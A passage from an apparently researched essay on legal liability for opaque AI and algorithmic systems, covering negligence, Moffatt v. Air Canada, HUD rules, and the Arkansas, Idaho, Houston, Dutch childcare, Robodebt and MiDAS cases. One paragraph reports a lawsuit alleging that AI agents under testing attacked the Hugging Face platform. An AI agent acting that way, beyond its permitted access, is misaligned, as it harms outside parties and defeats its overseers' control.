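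In extreme cases a court might follow *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002). Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, the workers developed a cancer, and scientists could not establish whose asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Courts have not applied this rule outside personal injury, so it is of little use to an applicant whose losses are financial.

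### Foreseeing the errors of an opaque system

Negligence law also assumes that a reasonable deployer could have foreseen the harm. Andrew Selbst, an American law professor, questioned that assumption in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020). People often use AI because it finds patterns that they can't. When such a tool gives a doctor an unexpected diagnosis, she may be unable to tell whether it is a mistake or an insight, because she would need to know the right answer to check. If she cannot predict when the tool will be wrong, its errors are unforeseeable to her, so she is not negligent for failing to guard against them, and the patient bears the loss.

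Selbst's argument is quite convincing for one doctor with one scan, but much weaker for the hospital that bought the tool. Courts generally require only that a defendant could foresee the kind of harm that occurred, not the particular victim or the exact sequence of events. A hospital can foresee that its tool will misread some scans, and can measure how many, even if it cannot foresee which ones. So the argument may excuse a caseworker without excusing the county that employs her. The hospitals whose sepsis model got worse after another company updated its transcription software without announcing it would have a better excuse, at least until they had reason to notice a problem.

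California's attorney general has made a version of this reply in a lawsuit against the AI developer OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI was well aware that its models do not behave predictably. On this view, knowing that a system is unpredictable makes harm more foreseeable, even if nobody could have guessed what form it would take.

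An OpenAI spokesperson said California's suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. That could support an argument that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it does little to show that the danger was unforeseeable. The state filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, and no ruling on the allegations had been reported by early December. Because the case relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, it may never produce a decision on foreseeability in negligence.

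Ramakrishnan would instead make breach easier to prove. Product liability law already has a malfunction doctrine, under which a jury may infer from the way a product failed that it was defective. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar doctrine in negligence for developers of foundation models. It would apply when a model does something closely analogous to an intentional tort or crime, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safe performance. The claimant could then take her case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong, though the jury might still decide in the developer's favour.

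This proposal would help the victim of an AI agent that emptied a bank account more than it would the home-care applicant. A score that is too low is a less obvious malfunction than a theft, and the proposal concerns the laboratory that built the model, not the county that used it.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability but doubts that liability alone can make developers look for new dangers. Fear of lawsuits can discourage them from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. Hand's formula only partly solves this problem. A court can fault a developer for not investigating if it can tell that investigating was worthwhile, but for a truly novel risk, the developer may have chosen not to collect the evidence the court would need. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulation under which government bodies or neutral experts ensure that developers investigate beforehand.

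The Taskforce is more confident in existing law. It sees no conceptual reason why negligence cannot apply to harm from AI, and it expects judges to extend precedents by analogy, as they have for earlier technologies. This is a good reply to the claim that negligence law cannot cover AI because AI is opaque, but it doesn't show that claimants will win. The Taskforce itself accepts that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless the law develops further.

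### Blaming the system itself

Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, a passenger whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to refund the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without pleading ignorance, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

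The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, interpreted Air Canada's argument as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, which included the chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages.

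The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot worked to decide this. Its ruling does not bind other courts, and the facts were unusually easy. The chatbot contradicted a page on the airline's website, so the airline could have discovered the error by asking the chatbot a question.

California's legislature has since barred the argument that the tribunal rejected. The bill became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025) and took effect at the start of 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff."

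The industry groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet opposed the bill as premature and bad for innovation. TechNet also warned that the bill could impose strict liability for any harm associated with AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability. The committee said it would only remove a theoretical defence that apparently no one had used in California and that would probably have failed. The law firm Baker Botts also reads the enacted law as removing one argument without creating strict liability.

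The law leaves a deployer with most of its defences. The deployer can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or entities, such as the vendor. The foreseeability provision is important because legislators seem at one stage to have wanted a broader limit on defences. The privacy committee's May 2025 analysis quotes another committee's view that defendants might argue that an AI had "acted unforeseeably", and that the bill sought to prevent this argument. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), a later analysis, explains that the Senate amended the bill on 2 September to clarify its effect on defences and evidence. The enacted version expressly allows evidence on foreseeability.

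A deployer in California cannot argue that the AI, rather than the deployer, caused the harm, but it can argue that no reasonable deployer would have foreseen what the AI did. Courts may find these arguments hard to separate when a lawyer makes both in one sentence. But a deployer that makes the permitted argument can expect questions about what it tested, what complaints it received and what it asked the vendor, and it will not have good answers if it did nothing to understand the system.

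### Protecting the users of standard models

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) once proposed giving landlords a defence based on their distance from the algorithms they used. The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination in housing, and a landlord can violate it without intending to discriminate. If a screening rule excludes far more Black applicants than white ones without sufficient justification, an applicant can bring a disparate impact claim, and the landlord's ignorance of the effect is no defence.

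In August 2019, HUD (2019) proposed three ways for defendants to defeat such a claim when the challenged practice relied on an algorithmic model. A defendant could show that the model's inputs were not substitutes for race or another protected characteristic and that the model predicted risk or served some other valid purpose. It could instead show that a neutral expert had validated the model, or that someone else was responsible for it. This last defense, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *HUD Proposes Rule That Could Make it Harder to Bring Housing Discrimination Lawsuits*, covered a model from "a recognized third party that determines industry standards", provided that the defendant did not determine the model's inputs or methods and used it as intended.

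HUD reasoned that a landlord using another company's model might have no access to its factors, or to the reasons for them, and so could not defend it. A successful suit against the landlord would remove the model from one business, while a suit against its maker could fix the problem for the whole industry. Wanting tenants to sue the maker as well is sensible, but that is a poor reason to stop them from suing the landlord, who chose the model and could have chosen another. The defence would also have encouraged landlords to stay passive, because one who noticed a skewed result and insisted on changing the inputs might have lost the protection.

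Upturn (2019), an advocacy group, argued that because models are complex and opaque, it was unreasonable to give their users blanket protection based on superficial criteria, as HUD proposed. It said that nobody can diagnose discrimination by looking only at a model's inputs, and that an investigator would probably need the design documents, training data, code and test results. HUD agreed that models are hard to understand but saw this as a reason to protect their users. Upturn had the better argument, because the people a model excludes understand it even less than the landlord does.

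The defence never took effect. HUD's final rule of September 2020 replaced it with a narrower defence for practices that predict an outcome, regardless of who had made the model. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the 2020 rule before it came into force, and in March 2023 HUD reinstated its 2013 rule.

Under the reinstated rule, the claimant must first prove that a practice has a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. If the defendant succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest. A landlord that doesn't understand its screening score will have difficulty at the second stage, because it has to justify a practice it can't explain. Ignorance tends to help a defendant when the claimant has to prove knowledge, but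 tends to hurt a defendant that has to prove a justification.

That rule may not last, because in January 2026 HUD (2026) proposed to remove its disparate impact regulations and leave the subject to the courts, following a presidential order of April 2025 against this form of liability. The removal was still a proposal when Lehman (2026) discussed it in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* on 27 April, and HUD does not appear to have finalized it since. If HUD finalizes the removal, tenants could still bring these claims, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act permits them, but judges would decide what a landlord has to prove about a model it did not build.

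## Public bodies that could not explain their own systems

Landlords and employers can sometimes cite their lack of knowledge as a defense, but government agencies have less room to do so when they take away something a person is legally entitled to. In the United States, the Constitution requires agencies to give reasons for taking it away, and an agency that does not understand its own system may be unable to give them.

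### A right to reasons

Procedural due process is the constitutional right to notice and a fair chance to respond before the state takes away liberty or property. "Property" here includes some public jobs, as well as benefits such as home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must tell welfare recipients why it proposes to end their payments and let them contest the decision before it takes effect.

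Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the cost of those safeguards to the government.

Suppose the county tells its home-care applicant only that her score has changed and that she will get 20 hours a week instead of 40. She may suspect that the caseworker ticked the wrong box or that the product ignores her condition, but she can't show either, so a hearing is of little use to her. This is true whether the county is hiding its reasons or never had any, so it doesn't help the county to prove that its ignorance is sincere. The ignorance weakens the county's position under *Mathews*, because an agency that doesn't understand its scores is unlikely to catch the wrong ones.

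This duty is narrower than many critics of government AI would like. *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) points out that the law has never demanded anything close to full transparency from government. The county would have to tell the applicant which of her answers had changed and how that reduced her hours, in enough detail for her to challenge the reduction, but it would not have to publish its vendor's code.

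### Arkansas home care

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and needs help to wash and to use the toilet. After she joined Arkansas's home-care programme in 2008, a nurse awarded her 56 hours a week, the maximum. In 2016 an assessor asked her similar questions and typed the answers into a laptop, and a new algorithm allotted her 32 hours. Crawford and Schultz write that the assessor couldn't tell her why, and that the state refused to explain when she complained.

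Almost half of the people in the programme lost hours after the switch, according to *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), a later decision by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit about the same programme. Residents sued in federal and state court, and the two cases depended on different kinds of notice.

In the federal case, *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, a judge held in November 2016 that the letters the state sent to individuals violated due process. He ordered the state to explain in plain terms why it was reducing someone's benefits, refer to the method it had used, and be as specific about the person's health as was reasonably practicable.

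The state case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, was about notice to the public. The residents challenged the validity of the rule that had introduced the algorithm. They alleged that the algorithm had cut their hours by 43 per cent on average, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the cuts, according to Justia's summary of the decision, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. In May 2018 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, found that the department had not given the public adequate notice before using the algorithm on about 8,000 people. He banned it until the department adopted a proper rule, the Associated Press (2018) reported.

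*Ledgerwood* is better known than *Jacobs* but less relevant to deployers who don't understand their systems. The department lost *Ledgerwood* because it skipped the public notice, and understanding its algorithm perfectly would not have changed that. If it had given notice, it might have won even without understanding the algorithm at all. The duty to explain a decision to the person affected came from *Jacobs*, the federal case.

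Officials admitted during the litigation that the department could not have explained much. Crawford and Schultz write that the system misjudged the needs of people with conditions such as cerebral palsy, and that this was discovered only through a careful examination of the code during the lawsuit. For an unknown number of people, the true reason for the cut may have been an error that nobody at the department knew about.

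Within days of Griffen's order, the department proposed an emergency rule allowing the algorithm without public notice. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt, the Associated Press reported in June 2018. The state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding in 2019. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department appeared to have circumvented the order by "running to the legislature", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

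By then the department had switched to another algorithm, which used assessments by nurses from a different company, Optum. Three residents sued after losing some or all of their care. They had appealed and asked for their care to continue until a hearing, as the rules allowed, but they went without the disputed services for two or three months. The department said the interruption was a mistake.

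The residents wanted damages from individual officials, who claimed qualified immunity, the US rule that protects an official from damages unless the right violated was clearly established. In 2022 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit refused to dismiss the claims. It held that the right to adequate notice was clearly established, and saw no fundamental difference between this case and *Jacobs*. An official who repeats a mistake a court has already condemned will find it harder to plead ignorance of the law. But the court assumed that the residents' allegations were true, and it left the officials free to claim immunity again later.

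In August 2025 the same court, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit (2025), later blocked a similar claim from Nebraska. Gillian Filyaw alleged that the state had ended her Medicaid without proper notice, but the court held that sovereign immunity, a state's protection against lawsuits it has not agreed to, barred her case. Her lawyers counted six other federal appeals courts that would have let it proceed. In some states, then, people may have a right to reasons that they cannot enforce in federal court.

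### Idaho disability budgets

Idaho's health department built its own formula for setting the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. When it cut their budgets in 2011, it called the formula a trade secret and refused to disclose it, according to the ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers represented the adults in the resulting lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

The arithmetic turned out to be easy to follow. The software started from a fixed sum, then added or subtracted money for each fact about the person. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, and added $8,881.87 for her living arrangements. But these steps don't show why a woman of her age should need $3,190.68 less care.

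The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the department arrived at such numbers. The department began with 3,512 records and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the rest had impossible entries, including a budget of $24 million, or identification numbers that matched nobody. That left 733 records the software could use, about a fifth of the original set. The department argued that this was still a statistically adequate sample. Judge Lynn Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested many unknown ones.

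The department knew quite a lot about the formula's results. Its staff estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of participants, or hundreds of people, received too little, but it had never checked the actual number. It also knew that it should recalculate the formula every year and had not. While staff still reviewed budgets by hand, they raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered. That figure probably overstates the error rate, because people with adequate budgets had little reason to ask for a review, but it should have led the department to check.

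A manager testified that the department had always intended to test the formula regularly, but that lawyers had advised it to stop any testing or improvement during the lawsuit. This is a real case like that of the imagined county whose lawyers advised against an audit. The lawyers may have had an ordinary motive, such as not wanting the formula to change during a case about it. The lack of testing became one of the main reasons the department lost.

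Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of property, which violated due process. He gave the department 90 days to file plans for improving the formula and testing it regularly. The department also had to define "health and safety", the standard on which many appeals depended, and find every participant a competent helper before confirming a cut. He awarded the residents' lawyers $400,234 in fees. The department had objected to paying for their investigation of the formula, but Winmill said understanding it had been crucial to their case.

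An outside publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, did own one part of the system, the booklet that assessors used to score each person's abilities. It said that copying the booklet would cost it money and let people prepare their answers. The department had kept the booklet out of appeal hearings, so participants could not prove that an assessor had scored them wrongly. Winmill weighed the publisher's losses against the risk of error and ruled for the participants. He suggested protecting the copyright with a court order and releasing only the relevant pages.

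In January 2017, Winmill approved a settlement that required a new budget tool. The department chose an assessment owned by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD). It then discovered that AAIDD would not let participants see the assessors' scoring manual, although AAIDD sold the manual on its public website. In its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho called the assessment a "black box" without the manual and refused to bar participants from seeing the manual. AAIDD had already given notice that it would not renew its contract.

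In March 2025 Winmill found the department in contempt because it still had no new tool, nearly three years after its deadline. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) describes this as a close call. Winmill faulted the department for deciding on its own to delay instead of asking the court for more time, but he did not blame it for choosing a secret assessment. The residents' lawyers had been in the group that evaluated the options, and it seems nobody had thought to ask whether participants could see the manual.

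The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (January 2026), a paper on possible savings, says the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare was "back to square one". According to the department's *About the KW Lawsuit*, each participant keeps the highest budget they have had since July 2011 while the work continues. The department's failure to produce a formula it can explain has therefore cost the state money and protected the participants.

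### Houston's teachers

Houston's school district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a product of the software company SAS that estimates how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results. SAS ran the calculations itself and kept its formulas secret from both the district and the teachers. Courthouse News reported that the district nonetheless announced a goal of dismissing 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. According to Midpage, a legal research service, the district did not verify or audit the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce them.

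When the teachers' union sued the district, SAS at first refused to let the union's experts see anything. It eventually gave one of them access, but that expert had to work at the company's office, use its laptop, and take notes with pen and paper.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) described the use of private algorithms to dismiss public school teachers as a new question in that part of the country. Judge Stephen Smith let the due process claim go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure that their scores were correct. For that claim, they did not have to prove that any score was wrong, only that nobody outside SAS, the company that calculated the scores, could tell. He rejected the union's arguments that the scores were irrational and treated teachers unequally.

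Smith saw no need to force SAS to reveal its formulas. He reasoned that if a district can't give teachers due process while relying on secret scores, it should change its policy, and the company can keep its formulas secret.

The case settled without a trial. Education Week (2017) reported that in October 2017 the district agreed to stop using "unverifiable" scores as a basis for dismissal and to pay $237,000 in legal fees. The district also agreed to set up a panel with teachers to discuss how it appraised them, according to the AFT, the national teachers' union. Crawford and Schultz write that the district stopped using the software altogether, which is more than those terms required. SAS was not a defendant and owed the teachers nothing under the settlement.

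### What the plaintiffs won from the makers

Crawford and Schultz argue that cases like these stop a system without holding its makers accountable. They describe the state in the benefits cases as "merely a shell to house unconstitutional activity" that private vendors had designed. In their view, the plaintiffs learned little about how the systems had reduced their benefits and gained little protection against future systems. Vendors could take similar products from state to state, training them on one population and applying them to another.

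This describes Houston well and Arkansas fairly well, but not Idaho, where a state employee built the formula at issue from the state's own records. Winmill could order the department to repair and test that formula without involving any vendor. The department had every opportunity to understand its own formula, but still didn't find out how often it was wrong.

The criticism also understates what the plaintiffs learned. Idaho's residents won the right to inspect and copy the models and data behind their budgets. In Arkansas, by Crawford and Schultz's own account, the lawsuit uncovered the errors affecting people with cerebral palsy. It is still a serious complaint that the plaintiffs had to sue to find this out.

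Crawford and Schultz are right about remedies. No court in the three cases ordered a vendor to pay, disclose its methods or fix its product. Orders to restore care in future do not compensate people who went months without enough of it, and most of the money mentioned in the rulings went to lawyers. Arkansas replaced one algorithm with another, and more residents lost care.

AAIDD gave up its Idaho contract rather than show participants the manual, and the court could not stop it. Treating AAIDD as a state actor might have made it answerable for the secrecy, but it is less clear that any court would have forced it to keep supplying Idaho. An agency can avoid the problem more easily by requiring, before it signs a contract, that the people it assesses be allowed to see how they were assessed.

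Engstrom is sceptical for a different reason. He thinks critics focus too much on a few disasters, such as Michigan's unemployment fraud system, and too little on cases where automation made government more accurate. He also warns that well-meant procedural demands can weaken a government that already acts too slowly. The Idaho case lends this warning some support. After more than thirteen years on the case, Winmill wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising settlements that try to reform whole departments. But the delays in Idaho began with a formula that nobody had tested, and testing it in 2011 would have cost far less than the litigation did.

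### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters when they claimed childcare benefit, and often demanded the money back. The courts did little to stop this until late. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family its whole benefit for the year, so some owed tens of thousands of euros. Engstrom puts the number of families at 20,000. More came forward once the government offered compensation of at least €30,000 each, and by 2025 officials had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

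Part of the Dutch childcare benefits system was opaque. From 2013 a risk model chose some applications for checking, and Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked them were not told why the model had picked them. But officials also targeted whole childcare agencies and their customers without using a model. The rule that parents lost their entire benefit over a small error was an interpretation of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019.

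Several politicians, including Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister from 2012 to 2017, said they had not known that the tax authority was wrongly pursuing thousands of families. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials. Its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law and that warnings had been ignored for years. The report also criticised parliament and the courts.

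In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo reached parliament only in 2020. Ministers who never saw it could truthfully say they didn't know what it said, but people in the organisation they were responsible for did know.

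The government resigned in January 2021, and Asscher stepped down as party leader. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, formed another government a year later and became head of NATO in 2024. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation of the tax authority, citing the state's immunity. The data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022. Both fines moved public money from one part of the state to another. In December 2024, Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

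### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic rather than a risk model. From 2015, the government compared the income welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the recipient could not produce old payslips, a computer divided the annual figure by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

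Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her annual income was A$13,000, or A$500 a fortnight on average. The scheme would treat her as having hidden A$500 of income in each fortnight she was on benefits, and would demand money back.

Nobody in government could plausibly say that this calculation was too complicated to understand. Ministers and senior officials instead claimed ignorance of the law, which based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it.

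A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging income in this way would be unlawful without new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later said no legislation was needed. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, said he had relied on his department. The commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask the obvious question of why legislation was no longer needed. Morrison rejected the findings. The commission also concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department that operated the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent.

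Officials had later chances to learn that the method was unlawful. From 2017 some members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that averages could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so the question never reached a court whose decision would have bound it. In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that the method was unlawful, and officials never had the advice finalised. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser reached the same conclusion.

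These officials kept deniability by leaving legal questions unasked or unresolved, which did not require opaque technology. Robodebt's algorithm was already easy to understand, so a simpler one would not have helped the scheme's victims, though a published legal opinion might have.

Few individuals have faced consequences. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had together broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It could not punish those who had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It agreed to investigate them in February 2025, after its inspector criticised how it had made that decision.

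Officials' knowledge also affected how much the victims received. The victims' first class action ended in 2021 with refunds, cancelled debts and A$112 million in compensation. The judge who approved that settlement thought the evidence then available pointed to a blunder rather than a conspiracy. After the Royal Commission published its evidence, the victims' lawyers sought more money for misfeasance in public office, a tort that requires an official to have known that an act was unlawful or not cared whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle, more than four times the original compensation.

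## The state action doctrine and the Michigan unemployment fraud system

The home-care recipients in Arkansas and Idaho and the teachers in Houston sued public bodies, not software companies. In Michigan, people falsely accused of unemployment fraud by an automated system also sued the companies that had worked on the system, claiming violations of the US Constitution. They first had to persuade a judge that a private company can break rules written for governments.

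### Why the Constitution seldom reaches a company

The constitutional right to notice and a hearing binds the government. A bank that closes a customer's account without explanation may have broken its contract or a banking law, but it hasn't violated her constitutional right to due process. According to Crawford and Schultz, courts assume that government has the most power over people's rights and should meet the highest standard, and they leave private wrongs to tort law and regulation.

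People who want damages for a constitutional violation by a state usually sue under section 1983, a federal statute that covers anyone acting "under color of" state law. Sovereign immunity normally protects the state itself from these suits. Claimants can sue officials personally, but officials can plead qualified immunity. A company that worked on the system is therefore an attractive defendant, provided a court will treat it as a state actor.

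Courts apply the Constitution to a private company when they find its conduct "fairly attributable" to the state. Otherwise, a government could avoid its constitutional duties by hiring someone else to do the work. In *Giron v. Corrections Corporation of America* (1998), a case about a privately run state prison in New Mexico, a federal judge reasoned that a government that delegates one of its functions must also delegate the constitutional responsibilities that come with it.

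### Three ways to become a state actor

Under the public function test, a court considers whether the company is doing something that traditionally only governments have done. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that Dr Atkins, a private doctor under contract to treat prisoners in North Carolina, was a state actor. Although medicine isn't exclusively a government function, the state had delegated to him its constitutional duty to provide medical care to prisoners, who couldn't go to another doctor.

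The court read the test narrowly in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private non-profit company to run its public access television channels, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that the First Amendment did not bind the company. Running elections is an exclusive function of government, but running these channels, supplying electricity, operating a nursing home and administering insurance payments are not. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the city had taken on constitutional obligations by creating a public forum and then contracted them out, so the company resembled the prison doctor. The majority accepted that outsourcing a constitutional obligation can turn a company into a state actor, but did not think the city had outsourced one.

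The compulsion test applies when the state forced a private party to act, or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the state's. *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) concerned nursing homes that discharged or transferred patients. The state required physicians to certify on a state-designed form that a patient needed nursing-home care. The Supreme Court found no state action because the physicians made the decision and the form did not determine it.

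Under the joint participation test, a court asks whether the government and the private party were so closely involved in the disputed conduct that they acted together. The leading example is *Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001). The association was a private body, but most of its members were public schools, and public school officials did nearly all its work. The Supreme Court held that this "entwinement" made the association a state actor. Having the government as a customer is not enough. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Court found no state action when a private school dismissed staff, even though nearly all the school's revenue came from state contracts.

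The tests overlap, and the Supreme Court has never ranked them or said that any single fact is essential. It acknowledged in *Brentwood* that attributing conduct to the state is "a matter of normative judgment". This gives a claimant some room to make new arguments, but it also makes the outcome of her case hard to predict.

### Prison doctors and paper forms

A doctor who reads a prisoner's X-ray and decides on treatment is a state actor, but a company does not become one by selling the prison an X-ray machine. Crawford and Schultz argue that many AI vendors are more like the doctor, because their products supply the core logic of the government's decision. One of their examples is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that uses 100 criteria from eight databases to rate how much danger a child is in from 1 to 20. The tool contributes to a caseworker's decision in a way that a word processor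 does not.

They think the argument is strongest when the agency cannot fix the system, when neither regulation nor tort law applies to the vendor, and when the dispute depends on information the vendor keeps secret. A vendor that is a party to the case has to produce relevant information, and a judge can order the other side to keep it confidential. The vendor would also have a reason to prevent violations, as a prison doctor does when prisoners can sue him personally.

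A vendor's lawyer could cite *Blum* in response. In that case the state wrote the form and private physicians made the decision. With many AI systems the roles are reversed, and a private company writes something like a form while officials make the decision. The lawyer could argue that if the author of a form is not the decision-maker, neither is a vendor whose score a caseworker merely considers. This argument is strong when the caseworker really does decide, but weak when the state acts on the score before anyone has looked at it.

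*West* also depended on the state's constitutional duty to treat sick prisoners. The Constitution does not require states to offer home care or unemployment benefits, but it does require a fair procedure before they take those benefits away. A vendor that only calculates scores could argue that it took on no part of the duty to provide that procedure, but a vendor whose software also issues the accusations, sends the notices and rules on the replies has taken on much of it.

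The functions that Crawford and Schultz list include evaluating public employees, assessing claims for benefits and investigating fraud. Few of the listed functions look exclusively governmental after *Halleck*, because private schools also evaluate teachers, and private insurers assess claims and investigate fraud. Crawford and Schultz reply that *West* depended on whether the person could get the service elsewhere, which an applicant for a public benefit cannot. That is a fair reading of *West*, but the *Halleck* majority showed little willingness to extend it.

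Assessing a defendant's dangerousness for sentencing has a stronger claim to be an exclusively governmental function. But in sentencing cases such as Wisconsin's *State v. Loomis*, judges have discretion to disregard risk scores, so the vendor's product is less likely to determine the outcome. Crawford and Schultz concede that the compulsion and joint participation tests may fit such scores less well.

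Crawford and Schultz also say in a footnote that their proposal would not affect companies that supply general-purpose AI. That exemption mattered little in 2019, when a benefits agency would have bought a product designed for benefits. Agencies now use general-purpose models, and an integrator can turn one into a benefits tool by adding rules and instructions. In the case of the imagined county, the exemption would presumably protect the laboratory but not the integrator. That may be fair if the laboratory knew nothing about home care. But if a court wanted a fault deep in the model repaired, the only party able to repair it would again be absent from the case. And if the county's own staff described each applicant to a chatbot and asked how many hours of care she needed, there might be no vendor to sue.

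### From questionnaire to fraud finding

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Judge Alice Batchelder of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, wrote that MiDAS ran the whole fraud investigation without any employee taking part. She was dissenting in part in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

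An investigation typically began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when MiDAS found a mismatch between someone's benefits and earnings. Like Australia's Robodebt scheme, MiDAS averaged income, but it did so over a 13-week quarter. In Batchelder's example, a woman who earned $1,300 from a new job in March would appear to have earned $100 a week in January, when she was collecting benefits.

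MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire that did not explain why the agency was suspicious. It first asked whether she had intentionally given false information to get benefits, but answering "no" made no difference. It then asked why she believed she had been entitled to the benefits and offered eight answers, none of which was that she had been entitled to them.

| Her response | What MiDAS did |
|---|---|
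| She needed the money; someone else reported for her; someone else filed the claim | Found fraud |
| No reply within ten days | Found fraud |
| She had not yet been paid when she reported; she gave net pay instead of gross; she did not understand how to report; she thought her employer had reported for her | Found an honest mistake and demanded repayment |
| "Other" | Took the case out of the automatic process |

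Crawford and Schultz write that an affirmative answer to even one question would produce a finding of fraud. The rules Batchelder describes were slightly more forgiving, but this made little difference because the US Department of Labor found that most automatic fraud findings came from a failure to reply, which the system treated as proof that the person had lied. MiDAS searched six years of old claims and sent questionnaires to addresses people had left and online accounts they had stopped checking. The agency did not follow up when letters came back.

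The agency next sent three letters announcing the finding and the debt. The person had 30 days to protest. She owed the benefits, a penalty of four times their value, and interest of 1 per cent a month. Batchelder calculated that someone who had received $400 four years earlier would owe $3,232: $400 in repayment, $1,600 in penalties and $1,232 in interest. If she didn't pay, the state took her tax refunds and part of her wages. The letters gave a telephone number for questions, but the state's Auditor General found that the agency had left over 90 per cent of calls to it unanswered.

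This process was easy to understand. The rules for turning answers into findings were short, and an official who read them alongside the questionnaire could have seen that innocent people had almost no way to say they were innocent.

The agency stopped the automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In November the Department of Labor reported that the agency's practices violated federal law in six ways. A lawsuit brought by the United Auto Workers union, a legal centre and several accused people ended in 2017 with an agreement that made the change permanent. The plaintiffs had not asked for damages (AP, *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases*, 2017). Michigan also passed a law against finding fraud solely because a computer has detected a discrepancy.

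### How often MiDAS was wrong

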